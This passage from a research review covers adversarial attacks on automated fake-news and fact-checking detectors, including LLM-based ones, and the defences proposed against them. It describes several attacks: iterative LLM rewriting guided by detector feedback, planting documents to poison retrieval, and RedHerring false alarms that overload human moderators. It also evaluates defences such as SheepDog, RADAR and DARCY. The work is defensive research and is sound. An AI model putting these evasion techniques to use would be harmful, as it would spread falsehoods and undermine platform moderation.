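Pavlíček and colleagues provide evidence against the second assumption. They tested a detector based on the 9-billion-parameter language model Qwen 3.5 on 65 Wikipedia claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". In small collections of evidence, 39 of these claims had no passages on their subject, and the detector got one wrong. The other 26 had passages that annotators had chosen for a related claim, and the detector got 15 wrong.

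When the detector searched all of Wikipedia, it was right about 14 of the 65 claims, down from 49. In 48 of the 51 errors, it called the claim supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the retrieved passages justified these verdicts, so some may be reasonable. But the pattern suggests that passages on the right subject can lead a model to a verdict they do not justify.

Retrieved documents can make a false story look more plausible too. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o score the plausibility of news from 1 to 10. With evidence, its average score for true stories rose from 7.8 to 9.3, but it also tended to give false stories higher scores. A report about last year's staff shortages at the hospital contains nothing about insulin, but it might make the new accusation seem more plausible.

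A topic filter can discard evidence before the retriever compares any documents. Aldahoul and Zaki added an optional filter that limits the search to false headlines in the categories it predicts for the text. The predictions included the right category for about 90% of the expanded and translated headlines but 78% of the multiple-choice questions. For the other 22% of questions, the search excluded the matching headline.

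### When the right evidence leads to the wrong verdict

A detector can reach the wrong verdict even if it has found all the evidence it needs. To reach the verdict, some detectors, including *RADAR* (2026), use a trained classifier that reads the article together with retrieved passages, while others prompt a language model.

Pavlíček and colleagues traced errors through each step for 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, which collects real claims with evidence from the web. They first used small collections built from the annotators' evidence, then Wikipedia and large web archives. The table covers claims for which the annotators provided evidence.

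| Where the evidence was lost, or what else went wrong | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Retriever did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| Selection step dropped it | 2 | 3 |
| Evidence reached the model, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Software failed | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Almost all errors occurred after retrieval when searches were easy, but with full collections, most errors occurred where evidence was missing or not retrieved. The two columns are not fully comparable, because for AVeriTeC the second shows whether the cited page was found, not whether the relevant passage was.

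In the small collections, the detector returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had judged true or false, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the language model itself gave no verdict. In the other 18, automatic checks overruled the model's verdict.

Some of these failures depended on wording. The model treated the phrase "started living" as ambiguous when it meant "was born". Another check looked for words such as "said" or "announced", then tested whether the evidence established who had made the statement. It overruled ten verdicts, seven of them correct. In one case, it counted the noun "states" as a reporting verb.

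An author could trigger a check against evidence by writing "staff say the hospital has run out of insulin". If the platform acts only on claims labelled "refuted", a verdict of "not enough information" is as useful to the author as "supported". Treating every story with that verdict as false would prevent this, but it would also penalise accurate reports of events that nobody else has covered.

Larger models did not solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten language models the same passages. The models answered "not enough information" for 8% to 38% of the 215 claims with a definite label, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did so least often. Some of those answers may have been justified, because the researchers did not check whether the evidence was complete.

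### Ten attempts against four systems

Bethany and colleagues tested how often rewriting could evade complete evidence-based systems. They used 500 political statements from PolitiFact and allowed up to ten attempts per statement, and the attacker saw only whether the system accepted or rejected each one. One GPT-4o program rewrote the statement, and another used the results to revise the first program's instructions.

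Three of the four target systems used language models and web search. The fourth, ClaimBuster, was older and matched claims by their words. The table gives evasion rates for the best word-level attack on each system, rewriting with fixed instructions, and rewriting that learned from earlier attempts.

| System | Accuracy before | Best word-level attack | Fixed instructions | Learning from attempts | Accuracy after |
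|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.20% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% | 69% |
| ICL | 71.20% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% | 50% |
| Verifact | 82.40% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% | 49% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.00% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% | 2% |

The evasion rates appear to be percentages of the claims each system initially judged correctly, not of all 500. For example, Perplexity's 19.95% matches 86 out of 431. The last column is based on this interpretation.

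The experiment counted an attack as successful if the system accepted a false claim or rejected a true one. About 85% of the statements were false, and the published accuracy and recall figures imply that each modern system had correctly judged fewer than 30 true statements before the attacks. At least two-thirds of the successful attacks on each modern system must therefore have made it accept a false claim.

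ClaimBuster's 97% is harder to interpret because its word matching often found nothing for a reworded claim, and Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer. The attack usually prevented a correct verdict but did not necessarily make the system call a false claim true.

The comparison with word-level attacks also gives rewriting an advantage. Word-level attacks need numerical scores, which the four systems do not provide, so they tuned their edits on a separate RoBERTa model. The rewriting program could test each version on the actual target. Bethany and colleagues argue that rewriting itself explains most of the gap, because it succeeded even with fixed instructions. However, the fixed-instruction attack also had direct access to the target, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of rewriting from that of access.

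Some verdicts might have changed without any rewriting. When Pavlíček and colleagues resent 293 requests to their system unchanged, 20 verdicts changed, although other repeat runs produced no changes. An attacker with ten attempts can benefit from this variation. Resubmitting each original claim ten times would show how much of the evasion rate is due to chance.

Successful rewrites tended to be longer, more complex and more tentative than the originals. Tentative wording can change a claim, since "the hospital may have run out" is weaker than "the hospital has run out". Two similarity measures and GPT-4o were used to check that each rewrite kept its meaning. People helped set the similarity thresholds using 200 other pairs, but no one reviewed the successful rewrites, so some may not be admissible.

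Bethany and colleagues associate vulnerability with three design properties:

- **How the system finds evidence.** ClaimBuster's word matching failed far more often than web search.
- **How closely it connects search and verdict.** A mismatch between the two steps should be less likely when they work as one process. The researchers credit part of Perplexity's resistance to this.
- **How accurate it is before the attack.** A more accurate system may have a wider margin between its normal verdict and the wrong one.

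The study compares only four systems, which differ in their language models and overall design as well as in these properties, so it does not show that these properties cause the differences. The accuracy explanation also fails for one pair. Verifact was more accurate than ICL before the attack but easier to evade, although both used Google Search. A causal test would change one component at a time, for example by giving ClaimBuster a dense retriever.

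The PolitiFact statements may also be a poor guide to how the systems handle breaking news, because web searches could have found existing fact-checks of them. The insulin story would have no fact-check at first, so a system might find less evidence for the right verdict.

### Looking for a lie that the evidence misses

An attacker who does not insist on a particular falsehood has more options. Chen and colleagues (ACL 2025) studied this kind of attacker by having GPT-4o introduce believable errors into 431 short NBC News stories from March 2024.

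In each of six rounds, GPT-4o wrote eight versions of a story. The researchers discarded versions that did not contradict the original or changed too much of it. A detector selected the most plausible of the rest, and GPT-4o used the detector's explanation of what was wrong to write the next round. After a manual check, 402 pairs of true and false stories remained.

The table shows AUC as a percentage, so guessing gives 50. Each entry compares the false stories from the first and last rounds.

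| Detector | No evidence | News archive | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.5 → 48.8 | 82.4 → 64.9 | 93.1 → 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60.5 → 54.0 | 81.3 → 67.4 | 93.3 → 86.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 58.6 → 51.6 | 74.9 → 62.8 | 82.6 → 73.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7 → 50.3 | 69.3 → 57.6 | 78.2 → 69.3 |

Without evidence, the detectors were little better than guessing even in the first round. Evidence helped a lot, and Google helped more than an archive of 811,000 news articles from the same month. The attack received feedback from GPT-4o with the news archive, so unsurprisingly this detector lost the most. Detectors using Google lost less, but their losses show that the errors also worked against evidence the attacker had not practised on.

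One story about an Iranian election shows how the search progressed. GPT-4o first moved the election to Saudi Arabia, and the detector gave the story about 2 out of 10. Another version kept Iran but gave the wrong cause for earlier protests, which raised the score to 3.5. A later version, with the wrong day and a different false cause, scored 9.2. The detector noted the wrong day in its explanation, so it had found contradicting evidence but still gave a high score.

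These versions change the facts, so they are not admissible rewrites of one false story. The experiment instead shows how an attacker can choose among many lies and keep those the detector rates most plausible. An attacker who wants to damage the hospital could replace the insulin claim with another false accusation, but one who needs people to believe in an insulin shortage has fewer lies to choose from.

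Detailed explanations helped the attacker. After six rounds, the AUC was 64.9 with explanations based on retrieved evidence, compared with 71.4 with explanations written without it. A platform could withhold explanations, but honest publishers would then find it harder to correct mistakes or challenge a verdict.

People who checked 100 of the final stories using Google reached 99% accuracy, so the information needed was available, even though the detectors did not always find it or use it properly. The results cover short English-language stories from a single outlet, and newer models may use the same evidence better.

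### Planting and altering evidence

The attacks described so far change only the text under review. An attacker who can also edit or publish other documents can tamper with the evidence. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, distinguish hiding existing evidence from planting new evidence that supports a false claim.

In one study, researchers kept the claims fixed and changed the Wikipedia evidence available to a BERT-based system. The attacker could replace the original sentences in some tests but only add new ones in others. The researchers measured the share of FEVER claims that the system judged correctly.

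| Change to the evidence | Attacker's access | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Nearly invisible character changes | Replace | 39.7% | 50.3% |
| Nearly invisible character changes | Add | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| Paraphrase that omits the key fact | Replace | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Paraphrase that omits the key fact | Add | 88.8% | 71.0% |
| Rewritten to support the false claim | Replace | Not tested | 49.2% |
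| Rewritten to support the false claim | Add | Not tested | 51.2% |

Hiding evidence worked only when the attacker could replace the original, but planting evidence worked almost as well without replacing it. In a stronger version of the planting attack, adding one sentence lowered accuracy on false claims to 44%.

The insulin story's author probably cannot edit the hospital's website, but can publish a second article that repeats the accusation. An evidence-based detector might treat that article as confirmation. The risk is greatest soon after publication, when the detector has few other documents about the event to check.

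Making the system reject true claims was harder. Abdelnabi and Fritz planted evidence against 150 of them and had some success, but the system often kept its verdict even when the new sentences contradicted the claim. They suggest that it relied on any agreement in the evidence and gave too little weight to contradictions. If so, the weakness helps people who write false stories more than people trying to suppress true ones.

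The attacks still worked when the researchers later paraphrased the claims, so a planted article could support versions of the insulin story that its author did not write.

The tests used an older, BERT-based model and only one source of evidence. A system that uses several independent sources may be harder to manipulate, and a current language model may detect a contradiction that the older one missed. But an attacker's planted article can affect the verdict on a widely read story even if nobody reads the planted article, provided the retriever ranks it among the top five results.

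## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts?

An attacker who learns that a detector checks articles against other documents can plant documents for it to find. Because attackers can adapt to any defence, testing one only against attacks chosen beforehand may overstate how much it helps. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues find that existing countermeasures mostly cover such predefined attacks. The weekly retraining that restored the detector in Horne and colleagues' simulation was also tested against an unchanging attack, since the copying sites never changed their method.

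### Training for the same label in every style

One defence against rewriting is to train the detector on rewritten articles. SheepDog, the detector by Wu and colleagues, learns from several versions of each training article, which a language model has written in different tones. Training penalises wrong labels, and it also penalises the detector for treating two versions of one article differently. A simplified form of this objective is

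loss = −log p(y | x) + λ (s(x) − s(x̃))²

Here x̃ is a rewritten version of article x, y is the correct label, and λ sets how much consistency matters. If the insulin story scores 0.9 in its angry version and 0.4 in a calm one, the second term is 0.25λ. It falls to zero when the scores match. It would also be zero for a detector that gave every article the same score, so the first term is needed to distinguish true stories from false ones. SheepDog is also trained to predict a language model's judgements about each article's content.

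AdStyle, a 2025 method by Park and colleagues, also trains on articles that a language model has restyled. AdSent, the defence that Tahmasebi and colleagues propose, instead tries to remove the tone before the detector reads the article. A language model rewrites every training article neutrally, with instructions not to change any facts, and LLaMA-3.1-8B learns to label the neutral versions. New articles go through the same rewriting before they reach the detector:

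f(x) = g(N(x))

If neutral rewriting turned every version of the insulin story into the same text, the writer's choice of tone could not affect the detector's label. In practice the rewritten texts still differ, so the protection is only partial.

Tahmasebi and colleagues tested both detectors on the 45 fake and 45 real articles in their PolitiFact test set. The row for publisher styles averages the results on four sets of rewrites by Wu and colleagues, in which fake articles imitate a newspaper or broadcaster and real ones imitate a tabloid.

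| Version of the articles | Fake flagged: SheepDog | Fake flagged: AdSent | Real flagged: SheepDog | Real flagged: AdSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 84% | 9% | 5% |
| Publisher styles | 82% | 93% | 19% | 20% |
| Neutral tone | 98% | 84% | 31% | 9% |

Neither kind of rewriting helped fake articles get past AdSent, and it caught more of them when they imitated a respectable publisher. Both detectors classified 90% of unaltered articles correctly, but they wrongly flagged about a fifth of real articles when these were written like a tabloid.

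AdSent's better results may be due to the size of its model, which has 8 billion parameters, while SheepDog uses the much smaller RoBERTa. Tahmasebi and colleagues did not fine-tune the larger model on the original articles, so their experiment cannot separate the benefit of neutral rewriting from that of a stronger detector. AdSent also has to rewrite every article with a language model before judging it, and the detector cannot recover any fact that the rewrite drops or softens.

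A detector can do well on the rewrites used in training and still fail on others. Training lowers the penalty for the rewrites it includes, but these are a tiny part of S(x), the set of admissible rewrites, and the attacker can search the rest. SheepDog's F1 score fell from 77 on the original GossipCop articles to 40 on the neutral versions, because it flagged almost everything. SheepDog had probably seen neutral articles in training, since the training rewrites that Singh and colleagues reused included a neutral tone. If so, neutral rewrites from a different set were enough to make it fail. AdSent scored 78 on the neutral versions, but it had trained on neutral rewrites made in the same way.

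SheepDog was less accurate on unfamiliar articles even without an attack. When Tahmasebi and colleagues trained it on PolitiFact and tested it on LUN, its accuracy was 67% on the original articles and 61% on neutral versions. Most of the drop from 90% on PolitiFact came from switching collections. AdSent did better on both versions of LUN.

The rewriting in these tests was fixed in advance, and no attacker knew of the defence. Someone who knew about AdSent could run their own copy of the neutral rewriting and look for wording that still scores low afterwards. The results don't show how often that would work.

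### Training against a generator that changes

*RADAR* describes a detector that trains in rounds against a language model, so that the attacks change as the detector improves:

1. The generator, a model with about 4 billion parameters, takes 500 real articles and puts false facts into them, for example by changing a number or reversing an outcome.
2. The detector, a DeBERTa model, trains on the 500 false articles and 500 real ones. It reads each article together with three related passages from a news archive.
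3. The generator receives feedback on articles that the detector caught. This names the five words that most influenced the detector, gives likely reasons for its decision and suggests changes. The generator also sees an earlier rewrite that succeeded.
4. The generator uses this feedback to rewrite the articles again, for five rounds in all.

The researchers compared this with training the same detector against an unchanging generator. They tested the detectors on a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, then on false articles written by GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model not used in training. The table shows AUC as a percentage, and the "fixed" columns give the better result from two ways of training against an unchanging generator.

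| Generator in training | Benchmark: fixed | Benchmark: RADAR | GPT-5.3: fixed | GPT-5.3: RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4 | 74.2 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 71.3 | 75.1 | 65.9 | 69.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.9 | 75.6 | 66.5 | 69.6 |

Training in rounds added 3 to 6 points, and the advantage remained against the unfamiliar model. But an AUC of 69 is too low for a platform to rely on the detector alone.

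The retrieved passages helped RADAR more than the changing generator did. They raised its AUC against GPT-5.3 Instant by 8 to 9 points, from about 61, but helped only when the archive held something similar. The AUC stayed at 61 for articles whose wording overlapped little with any retrieved passage and rose by 9 to 11 points for the rest. The insulin story would probably benefit little on its first day, when the archive is unlikely to hold similar coverage.

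GPT-5.3 Instant was an unseen attacker but not an adaptive one, because it got no feedback from the detector. The researchers also did not repeat the training with different random starting points, and one result suggests that chance may matter. The detector's AUC was 66.5 when the Qwen generator's weights were updated without the feedback or the successful examples, lower than the 71.4 it reached against a generator that never changed.

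The results don't include a false-alarm rate, so the harm to honest publishers is unknown. All the attacks insert false facts into real articles, so the results provide little evidence about how the defences would handle the insulin story's author, who already has a false story and needs to reword it.

### Training on malicious comments

Detectors that read comments need other training, because the attacker can leave the article alone and write beneath it. CogniDir, the detector by Tong and colleagues, trains on comments that distort facts, confuse the argument or manipulate emotions. After each pass through the training data, the researchers calculate a vulnerability score s for each kind of comment. The score depends on how often the detector is wrong and on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The share of kind j in the next pass is then

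pⱼ = (sⱼ + 1) / Σ (sₖ + 1)

where the sum covers all three kinds. Scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, for example, would give shares of 31%, 33% and 35%. In the experiment, accuracy on emotional comments rose from 59% to 82% during training, and the gap between the easiest and hardest kinds fell from 23 to 8 percentage points.

The F1 scores below come from two collections of Chinese posts and a small English one, RumourEval-19, with only 55 test items.

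| Collection | Original comments | Malicious comments, before training on them | Malicious comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |
| Weibo20 | 0.936 | 0.728 | 0.947 |
| RumourEval-19 | 0.822 | 0.552 | 0.812 |

The recovery is almost complete, and on Weibo20 the trained detector did slightly better with malicious comments than with the original ones. This may be because each malicious comment pushes towards the wrong label, so a detector that recognises this kind of comment can learn to conclude the opposite. An attacker who knew this could post comments of the same kind that push towards the correct label, and the detector might then choose the wrong label.

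Choosing the comments with random scores instead of vulnerability scores also lowered F1 by 12 to 20 points, a surprisingly large drop given that the formula usually changes the mixture only a little.

The same three language models wrote the comments for training and testing. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully test other models or instructions, and that generated comments cannot represent everything real users write. It is unclear whether the scores for original comments come from the detector before or after it trained on malicious ones, so how much this training worsens detection on ordinary posts is uncertain.

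### Traps for attackers, and false alarms

An operator can try to detect the manipulation instead of labelling the manipulated article correctly. DARCY, the defence by Le and colleagues, sets traps for attackers who search for a short phrase that changes any article's label. The operator picks a few trap words, adds them to training texts and gives those texts the opposite label. The detector learns to connect the trap words with that label, so the attacker's search tends to find those words or similar ones. A second network, the alarm, learns to recognise the effect that trap words have inside the detector.

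DARCY is unusual because Le and colleagues tested it against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Most of these tests used film reviews, sentences labelled as fact or opinion, and news topics, and were run on BERT and two older types of network.

| What the attacker knows or does | How well the alarm works |
|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the traps | AUC of 99% in most cases |
| Skips the 20 most promising words at each step | Catches 85–100% of attacks with five traps per label |
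| Knows there are traps and trains a copy of the alarm | Catches almost none with one trap, and over 98% with ten or more |
| Trains a copy and also skips promising words | Catches up to 20 percentage points fewer with five traps or less, but recovers with 15 |
| Can use the real alarm during the search | Catches far fewer, however many traps there are |

More traps therefore help against an attacker who only knows that they exist, but the defence depends on keeping the alarm private. In the case study on fake news, three traps caught up to 99% of the attacks, apparently against an attacker who did not know about them. Adding the traps usually changed the detector's F1 score on ordinary text by no more than 1%. However, they work only against attacks that search for a fixed phrase. A language model that rewrites the whole insulin story does no such search, so it would hit a trap only by chance.

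An attacker can also set off this kind of alarm on purpose. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a platform that sends a post to a human moderator whenever a tampering detector raises an alarm. The attack finds influential words in a text and inserts words beside them that trigger the alarm but leave the classifier's label correct. Moderators then see warnings about texts that the classifier has labelled correctly, and may start ignoring the warnings or switch the detector off.

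Rusert tested three tampering detectors on news topics and film reviews. The first deletes words in turn and checks how the classifier's output changes, the second replaces rare words with common synonyms, and the third adds a small disturbance to the input and checks whether the label changes. On average, the attack reduced the share of texts that passed without an alarm by 62 percentage points for the second detector and 39 for each of the others. The classifier's accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points.

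Three people then judged whether texts had been attacked, after seeing the labels from the classifier and the tampering detector. Their majority verdict matched the detector's on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts with ordinary word-swapping attacks and 41% of RedHerring texts. People often disagreed with the detector, but the study did not follow moderators over time to see whether they stopped using it. The detector's alarms on attacked texts were also not entirely wrong, since those texts had been altered.

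Retraining helped only slightly. Rusert trained one detector on RedHerring texts and ran the attack again on the retrained version, which is a proper test against an adaptive attacker. On film reviews, the detector's accuracy under attack rose from 3–11% to 12–16%.

A simpler defence counts an alarm only when the classifier is less than about 90% confident in its label. For the detector that replaces rare words, this raised accuracy on RedHerring news texts from 35% to 83% but lowered the share of ordinary attacks caught from 97% to 89%. Rusert did not rerun the attack with this rule in place, and an attacker who knew of it could try to keep the classifier's confidence just below 90%. The rule also looks risky for fake news. The prompted models that Singh and colleagues tested stayed confident in their wrong labels on restyled articles, so a platform using the rule would discard correct alarms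 about such articles.

### Limiting attempts and feedback

A platform can also limit queries, so that an attacker has fewer chances to learn what gets past the detector. This works well against programs that need hundreds of attempts, such as BERT-ATTACK, but less well against TREPAT, which needs far fewer. Some of the rewrites in Mehdiyev's test got past the detectors without any trial submissions.

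Limits are also hard to enforce fairly. Someone with 20 accounts and ten attempts on each has 200 attempts. The platform could count attempts per story instead, but it would have to recognise reworded versions as the same story. Aldahoul and Zaki's matching system could often do this, but it wrongly flagged some true headlines. With errors like these, two honest newspapers might use up each other's attempts. A newspaper that updates its report on a hospital emergency 12 times in a day would reach a limit of ten by itself.

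Hiding the score makes each attempt less informative, but the rewriting program by Bethany and colleagues succeeded with labels alone. It always received those labels, so its results do not show what would happen if an attacker received no answer at all. Withholding explanations should also help, because detailed explanations helped the attacker in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Delaying the detector's label should hinder attackers most when news is fresh. If the writer of the insulin story had to wait two days for each label, ten attempts would take almost three weeks, and most readers would have lost interest by then. But an honest newspaper would also wait two days to learn that the detector had wrongly flagged its report, or that a correction had failed to clear it. The delay would not slow an attacker who had a private copy of the detector.

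Human reviewers can catch what software misses, as they did with the false stories from Chen and colleagues' attack, but only if the articles reach them. The number of articles makes this difficult. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 articles are attacks, and an alarm catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These rates are close to the best reported for DARCY. Reviewers would receive 99 attacks and 1,998 ordinary articles, so fewer than 5% of the flagged articles would be attacks. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 350 hours, and the 1,998 honest authors would have to wait for a decision.

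Attackers can therefore target reviewers' time too. By setting off false alarms, they can lengthen the review queue without getting any false stories past the detector. Wei and colleagues recommend reserving resource-intensive checks and human review for high-risk cases. This would shorten the queue, but it would also give attackers a reason to target the software that assesses risk.

### What a fair test needs

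In a fair test, researchers train the defence, stop changing it, and tell the attacker how it works. The attacker then searches for new adversarial examples against it. Reusing old examples tests only whether the defence stops attacks designed for its predecessor. Le and colleagues ran a fair test on DARCY, and Rusert ran one on the retrained tampering detector. Both found weaknesses that the earlier attacks had not revealed.

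Evaluators should also state the attacker's query budget and report results for several budgets. One attempt shows what simple rewriting achieves, ten or 50 might resemble what a platform allows, and unlimited attempts on a private copy show what happens if someone leaks the detector. They should specify whether the attacker sees scores, labels or nothing, and whether practice on other articles counts towards the budget.

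A defence should be tested against at least one rewriting model that was absent from its training data, and preferably several from different developers, because the most damaging model varied between detectors in Mehdiyev's test. Testing against an attacker who knows about the detector is a separate requirement. GPT-5.3 Instant was new to RADAR but was given no information about it, while an attacker could know everything about SheepDog and still use the model that wrote its training articles.

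People then have to read a sample of the successful rewrites and decide whether each is admissible. Automatic similarity scores can help choose the sample, but in the CheckThat! competition they were high for rewrites that people rejected.

The final score should cover everything from the relevance filter to the human reviewer:

evasion rate = (caught articles with an admissible rewrite that the whole system lets through) / (false articles caught in their original wording)

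Suppose the system caught 200 false articles before the attack. Within ten attempts, the attacker gets rewrites of 80 of them past the filter and the detector. Readers find that 20 of those rewrites no longer make the same claim, and moderators stop 15 of the remaining 60. That leaves 45 successful evasions out of 200, a rate of 22.5%, although the detector's label changed for 40% of the articles.

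Wei and colleagues also call for reporting results on clean and attacked inputs together, because a defence can look strong just by rejecting many inputs. SheepDog's results on the neutral GossipCop articles would have looked excellent if Tahmasebi and colleagues had reported only the fake articles it caught. The clean articles in such a test should include accurate reports by amateurs, tabloids and small local sites, because these are the most likely to be written in a style the detector associates with fake news.
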